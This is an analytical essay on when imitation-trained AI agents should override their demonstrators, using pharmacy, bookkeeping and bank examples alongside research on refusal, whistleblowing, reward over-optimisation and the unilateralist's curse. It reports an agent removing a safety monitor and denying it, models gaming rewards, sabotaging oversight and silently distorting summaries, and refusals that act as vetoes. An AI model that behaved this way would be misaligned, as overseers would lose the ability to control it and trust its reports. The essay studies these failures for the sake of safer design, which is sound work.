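### Cases that nobody has counted

Suppose the pharmacy has for years filled prescriptions that sedate nursing-home residents mainly to make them easier to look after. Its pharmacists questioned two of 5,000 such prescriptions. Two cases fall below any of the usual thresholds, so SPIBB would keep filling the prescriptions as the pharmacists did.

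The more widely people accept a wrong, the fewer records there are of anyone doing otherwise, so a rule based on counts is least likely to correct the errors that demonstrators share. In one of the tests by Sharma and colleagues, a simulated expert took the worst possible action 90% of the time in a few places, and their method learned to do better from the other 10%. If the expert had always made the same mistake, the records would have contained nothing better to learn from.

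More records of questioned prescriptions would not settle the matter, because someone must also score the results. A pharmacy's files might show falls and hospital admissions, but they probably won't show whether a resident spent the year too drowsy to talk to her family. If the score leaves out that harm, adding more cases won't reveal it.

The variant of SPIBB that can drop rare actions would help with some harmful actions. If one pharmacist in a hundred sold patients' details to advertisers, a system using this variant could stop copying that pharmacist and do what the rest do. It cannot correct the sedation, because the harmful action in that case is common.

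Other moral cases are rare because the whole situation is new. The advice to copy when in doubt then gives little guidance, since no demonstrator has faced anything similar. An imitator's guess about what people would do lacks the safety of a practice they have tried, so the system has more reason to ask someone than to trust that guess.

A count threshold also takes no account of the stakes, since a system needs the same number of cases to delay a vitamin as to withhold insulin. The threshold set by b and c differs between the two, and the system can estimate p by reasoning as well as by counting cases. Telephoning the doctor about a sedative takes five minutes, while a needless prescription may last for months. If b is 99 times c, the system should call whenever the chance that the prescription is wrong exceeds 1%, even if no pharmacist has ever called before.

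### Principles in place of counts

People who face a new moral problem usually rely on principles, and a system might do the same. *Moral Rebel Agents* (2026) examines agents that weigh moral considerations while they carry out a task and can override a user's command. The paper describes this as an open challenge for agents that must act in real time with incomplete knowledge. A principle can replace counts of observed results only if it justifies confidence in cases where nobody has observed the results.

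Something similar already works for physical facts. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (Engelen, Pérez and Suilen, 2025) extended SPIBB to tasks where some situations are known to follow the same probabilities. If a robot crosses a frozen lake and the ice is equally slippery everywhere, a slip in one place is evidence about every other place. The system can add up the counts from all these places and compare the total with the threshold. Together with a way of ruling out actions in advance, this reduced the data needed by several orders of magnitude without weakening the guarantee.

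A moral principle could pool cases in the same way. The principle that nobody should be sedated for someone else's convenience covers hospitals, prisons and private homes as well as nursing homes. Ten scored cases from each of 60 settings would give a system 600 cases, enough to establish a 5-point improvement.

But the cases have to be alike in the ways that matter. Suppose that following the principle improves the outcome by 10 points in three quarters of the settings and worsens it by 10 points in the rest. The average improvement is 5 points, so 600 cases would seem to confirm the principle, and the system would then harm people in a quarter of the settings. Engelen and colleagues assume that the cases share the relevant structure, but ethical disagreements are often about whether two cases are relevantly alike.

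Their method for ruling out actions needs no data. It calculates the best and worst possible results of each action. If one action's best result is worse than another's worst result, the system can discard the first action without knowing any probabilities. A few moral choices are this clear, such as whether to give a patient a drug they are known to be fatally allergic to when an equally good alternative is available. Most are less clear, because a bad practice occasionally turns out well and a good one occasionally turns out badly.

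A system with only a few simple principles also resembles the robots with missing features in Milli and colleagues' simulations, so it will probably depart too often, while one that takes many considerations into account is more likely to recognise when an unusual decision makes sense. For example, a system that knows only that large doses of opioids are dangerous will object to prescriptions for cancer patients who need those doses because they have developed a tolerance.

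Developers could adapt the trial period to test for this. Before the system can use its principles to override anyone, it would apply them to ordinary decisions and record how often it disagreed with the people who made those decisions. Frequent disagreement would suggest that the principles leave something out. It could equally mean that the people share a fault, as in the nursing homes, and the test cannot distinguish the two.

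Principles are therefore most useful where a wrong departure would do little harm. A general principle against sedating people for convenience gives the pharmacy system enough reason to telephone the doctor, because even a weak suspicion is enough to justify a call. It does not justify withholding the drug, because the resident might be in severe distress for reasons not recorded on the prescription. The system would first need to be far more certain that she is not.

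## What should a system do instead of copying?

When a system decides not to copy its demonstrators, it should have stronger evidence for actions that leave people less control. If it doubts a prescription, for example, it should need stronger evidence to withhold the drug than to phone the doctor, who could then decide what to do.

### Six responses to a false date

Suppose a company trains an office agent on five years of clerks' records. The agent is a language model that enters receipts into the company's accounts. Early each January, the clerks entered most new receipts with the date 31 December. The agent now has a receipt dated 6 January for £400 of office chairs. If it copied the clerks, it would backdate the receipt.

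The clerks may have had a good reason. If the chairs arrived in December and the shop issued the receipt late, the cost belongs to the old year, and a busy clerk might change the date instead of adding a note. But the entries would look the same if the clerks had been helping managers use up budgets that expired on 31 December, or moving costs into the old year to cut the company's tax bill.

The table lists six things the agent could do, ordered from the least to the most it would decide on its own. The losses are invented, on a scale where a correct departure gains 1. The confidence needed for each option follows from the threshold in the previous section.

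| Response | What the agent does | Loss if the clerks were right | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask | Asks the office manager which date to use | 0.02 | 2% |
| Warn and comply | Enters 31 December and tells her that the receipt has a different date | 0.05 | 5% |
| Decline openly | Leaves the receipt for her to enter and explains why | 0.25 | 20% |
| Do a safer version | Enters 6 January, adds a note and tells her | 0.5 | 33% |
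| Act against her wishes | Enters 6 January after she has insisted on 31 December | 4 | 80% |
| Report to a third party | Sends the records to the tax authority | 99 | 99% |

A needless question wastes a minute of the manager's time, but a mistaken report could start an investigation that gets an innocent clerk fired, and the agent cannot take the report back.

The responses also differ in whether anyone can catch the agent's mistake in time. If the agent asks, the manager may remember that the chairs arrived in December. If it enters 6 January after she has insisted on 31 December, it has overruled the person most likely to know. Her insistence is evidence either that the date is right or that she is part of the fraud, and the agent would need a good reason to believe the second.

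The order can change with the stakes. If the false dates hid theft from a pension fund, a correct report would do far more good, so the agent would need less confidence to make one. Warning the manager and then complying can also be worse than declining. If the company files its tax return before the manager reads the warning, the agent has helped to falsify the return.

Asking also has drawbacks. Mirsky notes that people may find frequent requests for clarification intrusive. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public document on how the company wants its models to behave, warns that too many requests for confirmation could teach users to approve everything automatically. The agent should therefore ask once about the clerks' habit rather than about each of the 300 receipts.

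### Guide dogs and safety traps

Researchers who study justified disobedience often use the example of a guide dog, which refuses to lead its handler into traffic. In Mirsky's account, how far a machine may go depends on how much autonomy it already has. An assistant with little autonomy can only suggest a correction. One with more can ignore an order, as the dog does at the kerb, or briefly take control, as the dog does when it pulls its handler away from an obstacle. A warehouse robot near the top of the scale might break through the fence around its working area to carry explosives out of a fire.

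One weakness of the scale is that a machine's level of autonomy reflects how much people trust it in general, but not how likely it is to be right in a particular case. In the fence example, people outside may be relying on the fence to keep the robot and its explosives away from them. The office agent may have access to all of the company's accounts, but its only evidence about the chairs is one receipt and a habit.

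*The Intelligent Disobedience Game* models the guide dog's problem mathematically, as a game between a leader (the handler) and a follower (the dog). The leader proposes an action, and the follower either obeys or disobeys. If the follower disobeys, nothing changes and the leader proposes again. The leader can recognise actions that reach the goal, but cannot tell harmful actions from harmless ones that fall short of it. The follower can distinguish all three kinds.

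The leader gains a point for reaching the goal and loses one for coming to harm. The follower gains a point for blocking a harmful action and loses one for blocking a harmless one. The follower's best strategy is to block harmful actions and obey otherwise. The paper shows that the leader will reach the goal in a finite number of steps if a safe route exists and both sides play their best.

The follower needs no reward for reaching the goal, which would make such a machine simpler to build. But this also creates what the paper calls a safety trap, a set of situations in which no action reaches the goal and no harmless action leads out. The leader may keep proposing harmful actions there forever, and the follower earns a point each time it blocks one, so it gains more from being in a trap than from helping the leader reach the goal. The leader can prevent this by proposing only actions that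 reach the goal whenever any are available, because the follower loses points for blocking them.

An office agent rewarded for every false date it refused to enter could have a similar problem and might never finish the January accounts. A refusal is more useful if the agent also proposes an alternative, such as entering 6 January with a note about the delivery. The agent also assumes less authority by offering to make this entry than by making it without asking.

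The game leaves out much of what makes the receipt case difficult. Its follower always knows which actions are harmful, while the office agent only suspects harm. In the game, harm falls on the leader, and an action that reaches the goal is never harmful. But backdating the receipt might give the manager what she wants at taxpayers' expense, so the rule of obeying every order that reaches the goal would fail here.

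### Reasons for refusing

Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, describe five tests that Gordon Briggs and Matthias Scheutz proposed in 2015 for a robot that receives an order:

1. Knowledge: does the robot know how to do it?
2. Capacity: is it physically able to do it?
3. Priority and timing: can it do it right now?
4. Social role: does its role oblige it to do it?
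5. Permissibility: would doing it violate any norm?

The office agent easily passes the tests of knowledge, capacity, timing and role, because it learned how to backdate receipts from the clerks' records and entering receipts is its job. An imitator will often pass these four tests when it copies its demonstrators, which leaves permissibility as the main ground for refusing. But the permissibility test has only two answers, yes and no, and the agent may think there is a 30% chance that the entry would be fraudulent. The test doesn't cover how the agent should act on that estimate.

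Slavkovik and colleagues argue that a machine should refuse only if it can give reasons, and that the reasons should suit the kind of refusal. A robot that cannot carry out an order should show what it tried and what happened. One that refuses because of danger should provide a safety analysis. One that refuses because of a norm should name the norm and explain why it exists. In the receipt example, the agent might say that accounts should show when the company incurred a cost, because lenders and tax officials rely on them.

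Checking every order this way would be slow, so the paper suggests checking only when something gives cause for concern, such as an order that interrupts other work. This could easily miss the clerks' habit of backdating, because an imitator has learned to treat it as routine. The paper also suggests checking randomly chosen orders to learn which kinds need attention. Random checks would especially help an imitator, since they do not depend on a harmful habit looking unusual.

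### Who may override a refusal

Slavkovik and colleagues also propose rules for when a person may overrule the machine.

| Reason for refusing | Can the user override it? |
|---|---|
| The task is impossible | No |
| Unsafe for the user | Yes |
| Unsafe for the environment, including people nearby | No |
| Unsafe for the machine | In an emergency |
| Unethical, antisocial or illegal | Yes |
| Inefficient | In an emergency |

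A user can override a refusal only if they have the authority to do so and accept liability for the result. If the machine objected on ethical, social or legal grounds, the user must first discuss the objection with it. The researchers reason that machines are tools that extend people's will, so a person who understands that an act breaks a norm and takes responsibility for it should be able to require it. Under these rules, the manager could discuss the agent's objection, accept liability and have the agent backdate the receipt.

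Slavkovik and colleagues propose two rules that are hard to reconcile. They do not let a user override a refusal that protects nearby workers, because those workers cannot consent to the risk as the user can. But they do let a user override a refusal to do something illegal or unethical. In one of the paper's own examples, an assistant refuses to send phishing emails, which trick people into giving away passwords or money. Under the proposed rules, the user could insist, although all of the victims are other people who have not consented.

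The rule on the user's own safety, as given in the researchers' table, lets users override refusals that protect them. Yet elsewhere in the paper the researchers accept that a blind handler should not be able to force a robot guide dog forward when a car is coming. The important difference is probably whether the person taking the risk knows about it. A surgeon who chooses a risky technique understands the danger, but a handler who says "go" may not know about the car.

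The table also classifies refusals by type, regardless of how serious the harm would be. A user could override a refusal to help with a ruinous fraud, but not a refusal to do something slightly unsafe for the surroundings. Liability does not fix this, because a manager who accepts liability may never have to pay if nobody discovers the false date.

A better rule would let people override a refusal when they understand the risk and would bear most of it themselves. When the harm would fall on others, the agent could decline and leave the manager to enter the false date herself. That would take her a minute and make it clear who was responsible.

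This works less well when only the machine can do the task. In another of the paper's examples, a robot taxi refuses to make an illegal U-turn on the way to a hospital. If the car has no steering wheel, refusing amounts to a veto. If the road is empty, letting the passenger insist seems right despite the law, which suggests that legality is a poor guide to which refusals people should be able to override.

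### Following a chain of command

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) starts from who has the authority to decide, and describes a chain of command that settles conflicts between instructions. Hard rules, which users and developers cannot override, forbid actions such as helping to build a bomb. Instructions from developers, who build products on the model, rank next, followed by instructions from users. Defaults cover whatever these leave open, and people can change them. For example, a user who asks for insults as a joke can override the default against abuse.

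The clerks are not part of this chain unless they are also users. The 2025 *Model Spec* gives files and tool outputs no authority of their own. If the agent found the old entries in a file, it should treat them as information about what the clerks did, not as an instruction to do the same. The rule helps less with a habit the agent learned in training, because the habit does not come in a message with an identified source.

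OpenAI says that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one its models should pursue on their own. It says that training models to obey only the instructions it considered good for society would mean "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". In its example, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company, and the model should write it without first asking the user to justify the business ethically.

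This is a good reason for restraint in a company whose models serve hundreds of millions of people, because its moral opinions would otherwise affect all of them. But OpenAI still makes moral judgements when it decides which rules are hard and which are defaults. OpenAI replies that people can read and dispute a published rule, whereas a model told only to be "helpful and safe" would settle such questions by itself. The drawback is that a model will sometimes help with a wrong that no hard rule covers.

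The 2025 edition limits what a model may do unasked. A model may politely push back, as a conscientious employee would, but should respect the user's final decision within the hard rules. It must stay within the scope of action agreed with the user, even if going further seems to be in the user's interest. It must not act "as an enforcer of laws or morality"; the edition's examples are whistleblowing and vigilantism. The office agent could therefore ask, warn or offer a safer version, and it could decline if backdating broke a hard rule, such as one against illegal acts. It could not secretly enter a different date or contact the tax authority on its own initiative.

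### Side effects

Many choices within an agreed task also affect things outside it. For these choices, OpenAI gives models a list of considerations to weigh against finishing the job quickly and well. The model should avoid actions that people can't undo, keep its actions in proportion to the objective, and reduce the chance of bad surprises.

The 2025 *Model Spec* gives the example of a user who wants to unsubscribe from unread newsletters and delete old promotional emails. It recommends showing the user the list of newsletters before unsubscribing, and offering to archive the emails instead of deleting them. This gets most of the job done while keeping mistakes easy to fix.

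Under the rubric, it would be better to enter the receipt as a draft that the manager can change than as a final entry. If a backdated entry would be hard to correct later, that is also a reason under the rubric not to copy the clerks. So copying is not always the cautious choice, even when the system is unsure whether its demonstrators were wrong.

### The October 2026 revision

OpenAI published a new edition of the *Model Spec* on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new editions and found the chain of command fundamentally unchanged.

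The new edition describes two ways for a model to fail. It can follow instructions only literally, which makes it least useful in the cases nobody anticipated, or it can privately decide what a person "really" wants and so replace that person's judgement with its own. The model can point out that a user may regret sending an angry email, but it must not treat its prediction as a decision the user has already made. Similarly, the office agent could warn the manager that she may regret the false date when the auditors arrive, but it could not enter 6 January instead on the expectation that she will change her mind.

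Mowshowitz also notes that the guidance on side effects is no longer a hard rule, so users can explicitly override it. The model must still treat side effects as real unless told otherwise, even when a task looks like a test. Another addition bars it from delegating work to get around a restriction.

OpenAI acknowledges that models do not always follow these rules. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company disclosed, a week before the update, that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

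### Machines that report wrongdoing

Reporting to a third party is the most disputed response. When researchers asked language models about crimes by friends and relatives, the models mostly answered that they would report them. *Whistleblowing and the machine* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026) argues that machines should be able to report wrongdoing, but only within a system of rules built for the purpose. It stresses that whistleblowing commits one wrong, breaking a duty of secrecy, to protect the public from another.

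The paper's case for a reporting function is strongest when the wrongdoer is the organisation that makes or runs the machine. Users cannot inspect how a product works inside, but the product may have access to that information. The paper's example is the software behind website cookie banners. Studies have found that some sites collect data without visitors' consent. A reporting function could alert the company, then an auditor if nothing changed, and finally users and regulators.

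The case for reporting users is weaker. The paper discusses a smart speaker that records people planning a terrorist attack, and a smart house that calls the police after detecting marijuana smoke in a teenager's room. If devices reported every suspected crime, people would have no privacy at home. The researchers favour very strong protection for that privacy and would treat reports about users as exceptions to confidentiality like those doctors make, rather than as whistleblowing.

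One proposal for reports about an organisation sets conditions that a computer could check. The machine must have had privileged access to the information, allege non-trivial wrongdoing and use an authorised channel. Reliable evidence must not contradict the allegation. The report goes first to the organisation's compliance staff, then to an independent auditor or a regulator if the staff fail to act or the matter is urgent. A pseudonym hides the source from everyone except designated investigators.

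These conditions would not prevent every false accusation. Somebody would have to ask when the chairs arrived, because the accounts do not record it and nothing in them contradicts the claim that the clerks committed fraud. As with the dangerous prescriptions, if fraud is rare, many of the agent's reports would be wrong even if it seldom misjudged a company. Fraudsters could also plant false records to trigger a report against a rival.

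An AI agent sees every receipt, while a human auditor may look at only a few. A clerk who notices a fraud may stay silent for fear of losing her job, but that fear need not stop a machine from reporting it. Companies, however, have little incentive to build a machine that might report them. Such a machine would cost money, reveal private information and give attackers another way to extract secrets. Slavkovik and colleagues want regulators to decide what machines may report, how the law should protect the engineers who build them and who is liable for a wrongful report.

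OpenAI leaves the decision to report misconduct to people. The 2025 *Model Spec* bars models from whistleblowing on their own, but the company runs automated monitoring for violations of its usage policies. After human review, it may refer cases to the police if they involve an imminent threat of serious physical harm or another severe risk to public safety. This reduces the danger of false accusations, but it only addresses misconduct by users, not by OpenAI itself.

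A company could combine the two approaches by deciding in advance what its agent should report. Its directors might instruct the agent to send every mismatched date to an internal auditor, and tell the clerks and managers that it does so. The manager could not stop a report by insisting on 31 December, and the agent would be following orders from people who outrank her. The auditor could find out when the chairs arrived before accusing anyone. If the directors wanted the false dates, they would never give this instruction, and only a reporting channel required by law would help.

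## What can go wrong when departures are allowed?

Suppose a bank trains an agent on the records of clerks who approved customers' transfers. The clerks approved almost everything, including payments that customers didn't realize were going to fraudsters. The bank now lets the agent depart from the clerks by holding any payment it classifies as a scam. Some customers will keep their savings as a result, but others may lose a house because the agent mistakenly held a legitimate deposit and it arrived late.

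The agent can misread what a particular customer wants, as the robots with missing features did. Letting it depart from its demonstrators also creates dangers even when it understands each customer correctly.

### A flawed measure of "better"

The agent needs a standard for deciding which payments to hold. The bank could ask fraud specialists to compare pairs of decisions, then use their answers to train a reward model, a program that predicts which decision they would prefer. The predictions will sometimes be wrong, so an agent that searches hard for high-scoring decisions will find some that the specialists would prefer and others that score well only because of the model's errors. Searching too hard for high scores, and so exploiting these errors, is called over-optimisation.

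Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how optimising language models against a learned reward model affects the quality of their answers. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a large reward model instead of people to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained other reward models, most of them much smaller, on these labels, then optimised language models to score well on those reward models. The large model's score, which represented true quality, rose at first and then fell.

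To track how far an optimised policy π had moved from its starting policy π₀, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(a) · log( π(a) / π₀(a) ), summed over all actions a

If the starting policy gives an answer 1% of the time and the new policy always gives it, the divergence is log 100, or about 4.6 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Let d be the square root of the divergence. When a model wrote n answers and returned the one with the highest score, the gain in true quality followed

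R = d(α − βd)

Here α is the initial rate of improvement, and β reflects how quickly the reward model's flaws cancel it. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, for example, quality peaks when the model picks from about 150 answers. Picking from about 24 million would be no better than taking the first answer. With reinforcement learning, quality also rose and then fell, but along a slightly different curve.

The problem remains even without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found a similar curve for methods that train a model directly on people's preferences.

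More data helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the achievable gain grows roughly with √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence the policy is allowed. By this formula, going from 30,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the achievable gain by only about 11%. Once K exceeds roughly log M, raising it more brings no benefit and may do harm.

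Since quality declines gradually, a developer can stop near the peak. But finding the peak requires a measure of true quality. The researchers had one because they had chosen a model to define true quality. The bank would have to keep paying specialists to check the agent's decisions.

A very capable system might fail more severely. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, study agents that pursue a fixed goal about outcomes. They prove that, under their assumptions, a sufficiently capable agent of this kind causes a catastrophe unless its designers supply an impractically large amount of information about what they want. In their model, simple or random behaviour is safe, and limiting the agent's capability by the right amount produces valuable results. The proof concerns agents that have a vast range of strategies, whereas an agent that can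 only send a payment or hold it for a day has far fewer ways to cause a catastrophe.

### Staying close to an imitator

Developers often try to prevent over-optimisation by penalising the system's KL divergence from a model trained to imitate people. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, this penalty worked like stopping training early. It did not improve quality at a given divergence, although they warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

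*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves that the penalty can fail when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning enormous errors are not rare enough. A policy can then get a very high score with almost no real improvement, while staying close to its starting point. The penalty works if the errors are light-tailed and unrelated to true quality.

Another weakness, which Cohen and colleagues identify in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, is that the imitator is only an estimate of the people it copies. Suppose no clerk would ever empty a customer's account, but the imitator cannot rule it out and gives it a probability of 1%. An agent that empties accounts 1% of the time has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the clerks.

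Their main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that considers every possible computer program as a model of the clerks and gives shorter programs more weight. Any program that predicts the clerks well has a variant that makes the same predictions until some new event occurs, such as the bank's first payment in a new currency. After that, the variant predicts whatever earns the most reward. Past records fit both programs equally well, because the event has never happened.

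If describing the variant takes 20 extra bits, it has about a millionth of the original program's weight. An agent seeking reward can wait for the event and then behave as the variant predicts, with a total divergence from the imitator of about 20 bits, or 14 nats. After the first few actions, the imitator assigns high probability to this behaviour, so continuing adds almost no divergence. More records barely help, because simple new events keep happening.

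The researchers tested part of this argument with Mixtral, an openly available language model. An agent played a teacher in a written conversation and earned more reward when the student's replies sounded more positive. It could diverge from ordinary Mixtral by up to 20 nats over the whole conversation. The agent learned to say nothing, which led the student to say nothing too. Each empty reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. The agent used much of its 20 nats on the first few silences, after which ordinary Mixtral also predicted more silence. Another language model judged ordinary Mixtral the better teacher in 89% of comparisons.

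A silent teacher is a mild failure, and Mixtral is not the ideal imitator described in the theorem. But the experiment shows that a limit on total divergence can permit behaviour that people would hardly ever produce.

Cohen and colleagues propose measuring divergence from the cautious imitator described earlier, which queries its demonstrator when its models of that person predict different actions. As long as the true model is among those it keeps, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator would. A system that stays close to the imitator therefore stays at least as close to the demonstrator. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version.

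The proposal would also block some warranted departures. It prevents inhuman behaviour by ruling out anything the clerks would never do. If they all make the mistake of never holding a payment, an agent under this constraint could never hold one either.

### False alarms across many copies

Suppose 100 copies of the agent handle an honest customer's payments over a year, and any copy can freeze her account. Each has a 1% chance of doing so wrongly. If their errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

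1 − (1 − 0.01)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

If the copies all make identical errors, the chance stays at 1%, but when one is wrong about her, all 100 are, so asking another copy for a second opinion would not help. The bank could require several copies to agree before freezing an account, but this helps only to the extent that their errors differ.

| Copies that must agree | Independent errors | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|
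| 1 | 63% | 1% |
| 3 | 8% | 1% |
| 5 | 0.3% | 1% |

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) analyses the general problem that when several well-meaning agents can each take an action alone, the one who most overestimates its benefit decides for everybody. In 1859, for instance, Thomas Austin released rabbits in Australia, expecting them to do little harm, although many other people could have done the same and had not.

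In one model, each agent estimates an action's value with a random error that has a standard deviation of 1, and acts if the estimate is positive. If the true value is −1, a single agent wrongly acts about 16% of the time, and at least one of four agents acts about half the time. The same reasoning applies when any one agent can block something useful, as a permanent member of the UN Security Council can. An AI system's refusals can work as vetoes in the same way.

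*The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) proposes a "principle of conformity", under which agents become less willing to act alone. One way to apply it is for each agent to require a higher estimated benefit before acting when more agents could act. In one version of the model, the best threshold is 0.54 for two agents and 1 for four. The paper also suggests leaving the decision to the group or an existing institution, with the slogan "comply in action, defy in thought". The bank could do this by sending every proposed freeze to one human team.

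*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* points out that the unilateralist's curse affects agents who act on their own impression without asking why nobody else has acted. In one example with 15 agents who are each right 75% of the time, a rational agent that thinks the action is good should take it only about 15% of the time. A majority vote would avoid mistakes more reliably, but both calculations assume that the agents' errors are independent.

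That assumption often fails for language models, which shared wrong answers in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that accurate models share errors especially often, and copies of a single model probably share them even more often. So the bank would learn more by calling the customer than by consulting another copy.

Conformity has drawbacks too. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that acting without society's consent has usually been beneficial, and notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support their principle. The Quakers who protested against slavery in 1688 could have followed the slogan while writing their protest, but someone who hid people escaping from slavery would have had to break it.

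### Invented reasons

If an agent departs from its demonstrators for moral reasons, people can steer it by inventing those reasons. A business rival with no authority to stop a payment might claim that it is part of a fraud, and a fraudster who wants a held payment released might claim that there is an emergency. Honest people make the same claims, and the agent often cannot check whether they are true.

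A story that works will also attract more liars. Suppose the agent hears 20 emergency stories a month and 18 are true. Releasing the money is right 90% of the time. If fraudsters learn that the story works and begin sending 180 false ones a month, the figure falls to 9%, even though the agent judges stories as well as before. A test before launch could therefore badly overstate how safe it is to believe these stories.

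Models may also assume good motives too readily, as they did with the doctor who reported a colleague's false billing. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026) uses the same story and again finds this bias. An agent with this bias might trust a malicious accuser too easily, but the evidence is indirect because nobody in the story was trying to deceive the model.

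The best protection is to limit what the agent will do on the basis of an unverified story. If someone alleges fraud, the agent could call the customer on a known number, and if someone claims there is an emergency, it could quickly bring in a member of staff. It would not move money in either case. Developers can also set limits that no argument may override. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, relies mostly on judgement but includes some things the model should never do. Fixed limits stop the model from acting on a persuasive lie, but they also prevent it from making an exception when a persuasive story is true.

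Copying the clerks would not remove this risk, because clerks believe false stories too, and a system that imitated them faithfully would learn to accept such stories about as often.

### Whether permission to override spreads

The bank wants its agent to overrule people only about scams. Training might teach the agent a broader lesson, for example that it may overrule people whenever it judges them to be wrong.

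Narrow training can have broad effects. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), models trained to give bad advice in one field began to behave badly in others. Models that learned to cheat on real coding tasks became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, though they did not become broadly misaligned. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues found that the effects vary between test questions, and that a model's internal activity before the narrow training helps predict where they will appear. Both studies taught models to do harm, so they are only indirect evidence about teaching a model to overrule people for good reasons.

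Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) come closer to that case in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*. They asked 22 model versions to summarise 940 pairs of documents. The documents in each pair differed only in their central claim, which agreed with the model's beliefs in one and contradicted them in the other. A faithful summary would report the claim either way and could add a separate disclaimer.

Every model was less faithful to the document when it disagreed with it, by 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points. Larger models tended to have larger gaps, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest. In a 70-billion-parameter version of Tulu 3, an open model, the gap grew from 4 points after training on demonstrations to 31 after training on preferred and rejected answers. On unsafe or socially biased claims, the share of Tulu 3's summaries that silently reversed the claim rose from 6% to 47%. Claude was more likely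 to refuse openly, which at least lets the reader know that something is missing.

The researchers think preference training teaches models that repeating a harmful claim is worse than summarising badly, and that models extend this lesson to other claims they believe are false. But when the researchers removed the safety examples from one training run, the gap still reached about 20 points, so lessons about unsafe content cannot be the only cause. If the bank's agent had the same habit, it might summarise a customer's complaint without her statement that the held payment was legitimate.

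Developers have some ways to limit the spread. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 200 harmless examples were enough to fully suppress the misalignment caused by training on insecure code. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) found that deliberately eliciting a trait during training can suppress it later. The bank might use this by telling the agent during training to overrule people about scams, so that the agent links the behaviour to that instruction.

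Good behaviour learned in training can also fail to carry over to new situations. Anthropic trained a model on ethical dilemmas similar to those in one of its tests, which improved the model's results on that test but not on separate audits. Training on documents about the company's constitution and stories about AI systems behaving admirably had a broader effect. This fits the company's view, as reported by Fortune (2026), that good judgement in new situations requires broad principles more than specific rules. But if the principles contain a mistake, a model that learns to apply them broadly will apply the mistake broadly too.

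### How human-like a safe system must be

One advantage of copying people is that the system's mistakes will tend to be human ones, which people have long experience with. A system that departs from its demonstrators may make stranger mistakes. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares defend an extreme version of this worry in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that current methods will give AI systems a complicated mix of alien drives, that a world satisfying those drives would be worthless to people, and that a superintelligent system could create that world.

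In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith doubts that AI motives will be entirely alien, because models learn human concepts such as honesty early in their training. But his main reply applies even if they are alien. The argument that such motives would lead to disaster depends on a system that cares about long-term outcomes and pursues them with enormous power. He accepts that under those conditions even human-like values with small flaws could be disastrous. He would rather build systems that follow instructions safely and refuse certain actions, such as resisting shutdown.

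A refusal of this kind concerns the action itself, so a person who refuses to lie will not tell one lie now to avoid telling five later. Carlsmith argues that an AI system's refusal need not work as it does in people, provided it holds in the dangerous situations the system actually meets. He compares it to image-recognition programs, which can misclassify pictures that would not fool a person but are still reliable enough for many uses.

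He concedes that a system pursuing long-term goals might find a harmful way to reach them that its refusals do not cover, and that alien motives make behaviour in new situations harder to predict. He thinks it would be extremely dangerous to rely on smarter-than-human systems with strange drives to refuse power.

His distinction suggests that it is safer to define the bank agent's departures by action, as in "Do not send a payment that looks like a scam", than by outcome. The goal "Minimise the money lost to scams" would give a capable agent a reason to freeze every account or resist being switched off while fraudsters were active.

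### Who decides and who pays

Somebody also has to decide that the clerks' practice is wrong. For chatbots, this is often the developer. Lawfare observes that Anthropic presents its constitution as a legal and philosophical charter, although it is a company's document. Integrity Institute's *Claude’s AI Constitution Series* objects to comparing the model with a trusted professional. Society gives professionals discretion partly because they can be sued, fired or struck off, none of which can happen to the model. Customers may still be able to sue the company that runs it, but they would need to show who was responsible for the decision.

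Stanford Law School's *AI Liability* uses the term "intelligent deviation" for an AI application's ability to depart from strict adherence to its objective when that is the best course. If nobody can predict how far the system will deviate, developers and users will struggle to manage the risk, and the system may become uninsurable. An insurer could probably price coverage for an agent that holds at most 1% of payments for at most a day, but would have much more trouble with one that may do whatever it judges right.

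When a model runs as several copies, it is harder to say who is responsible for a mistake. *How to Count AIs* (2026) notes that two copies of the same model may have very different goals if their initial instructions differ. It proposes placing AI agents inside a company-like body called an "A-corp", which would control resources and decide what each agent may do. *The Law of Stop* (2026) argues that regulators should rely on permissions and controls outside the agent, because nothing inside it can guarantee that it will stop when told. For example, the bank's payment system could automatically release any hold after a day unless a member of staff extended it.

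Following common practice does not always protect a company from liability. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, a US appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for cargo lost in a storm because their tugs lacked working radios that could have received weather warnings. Few other tug owners provided radios, but the court held that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

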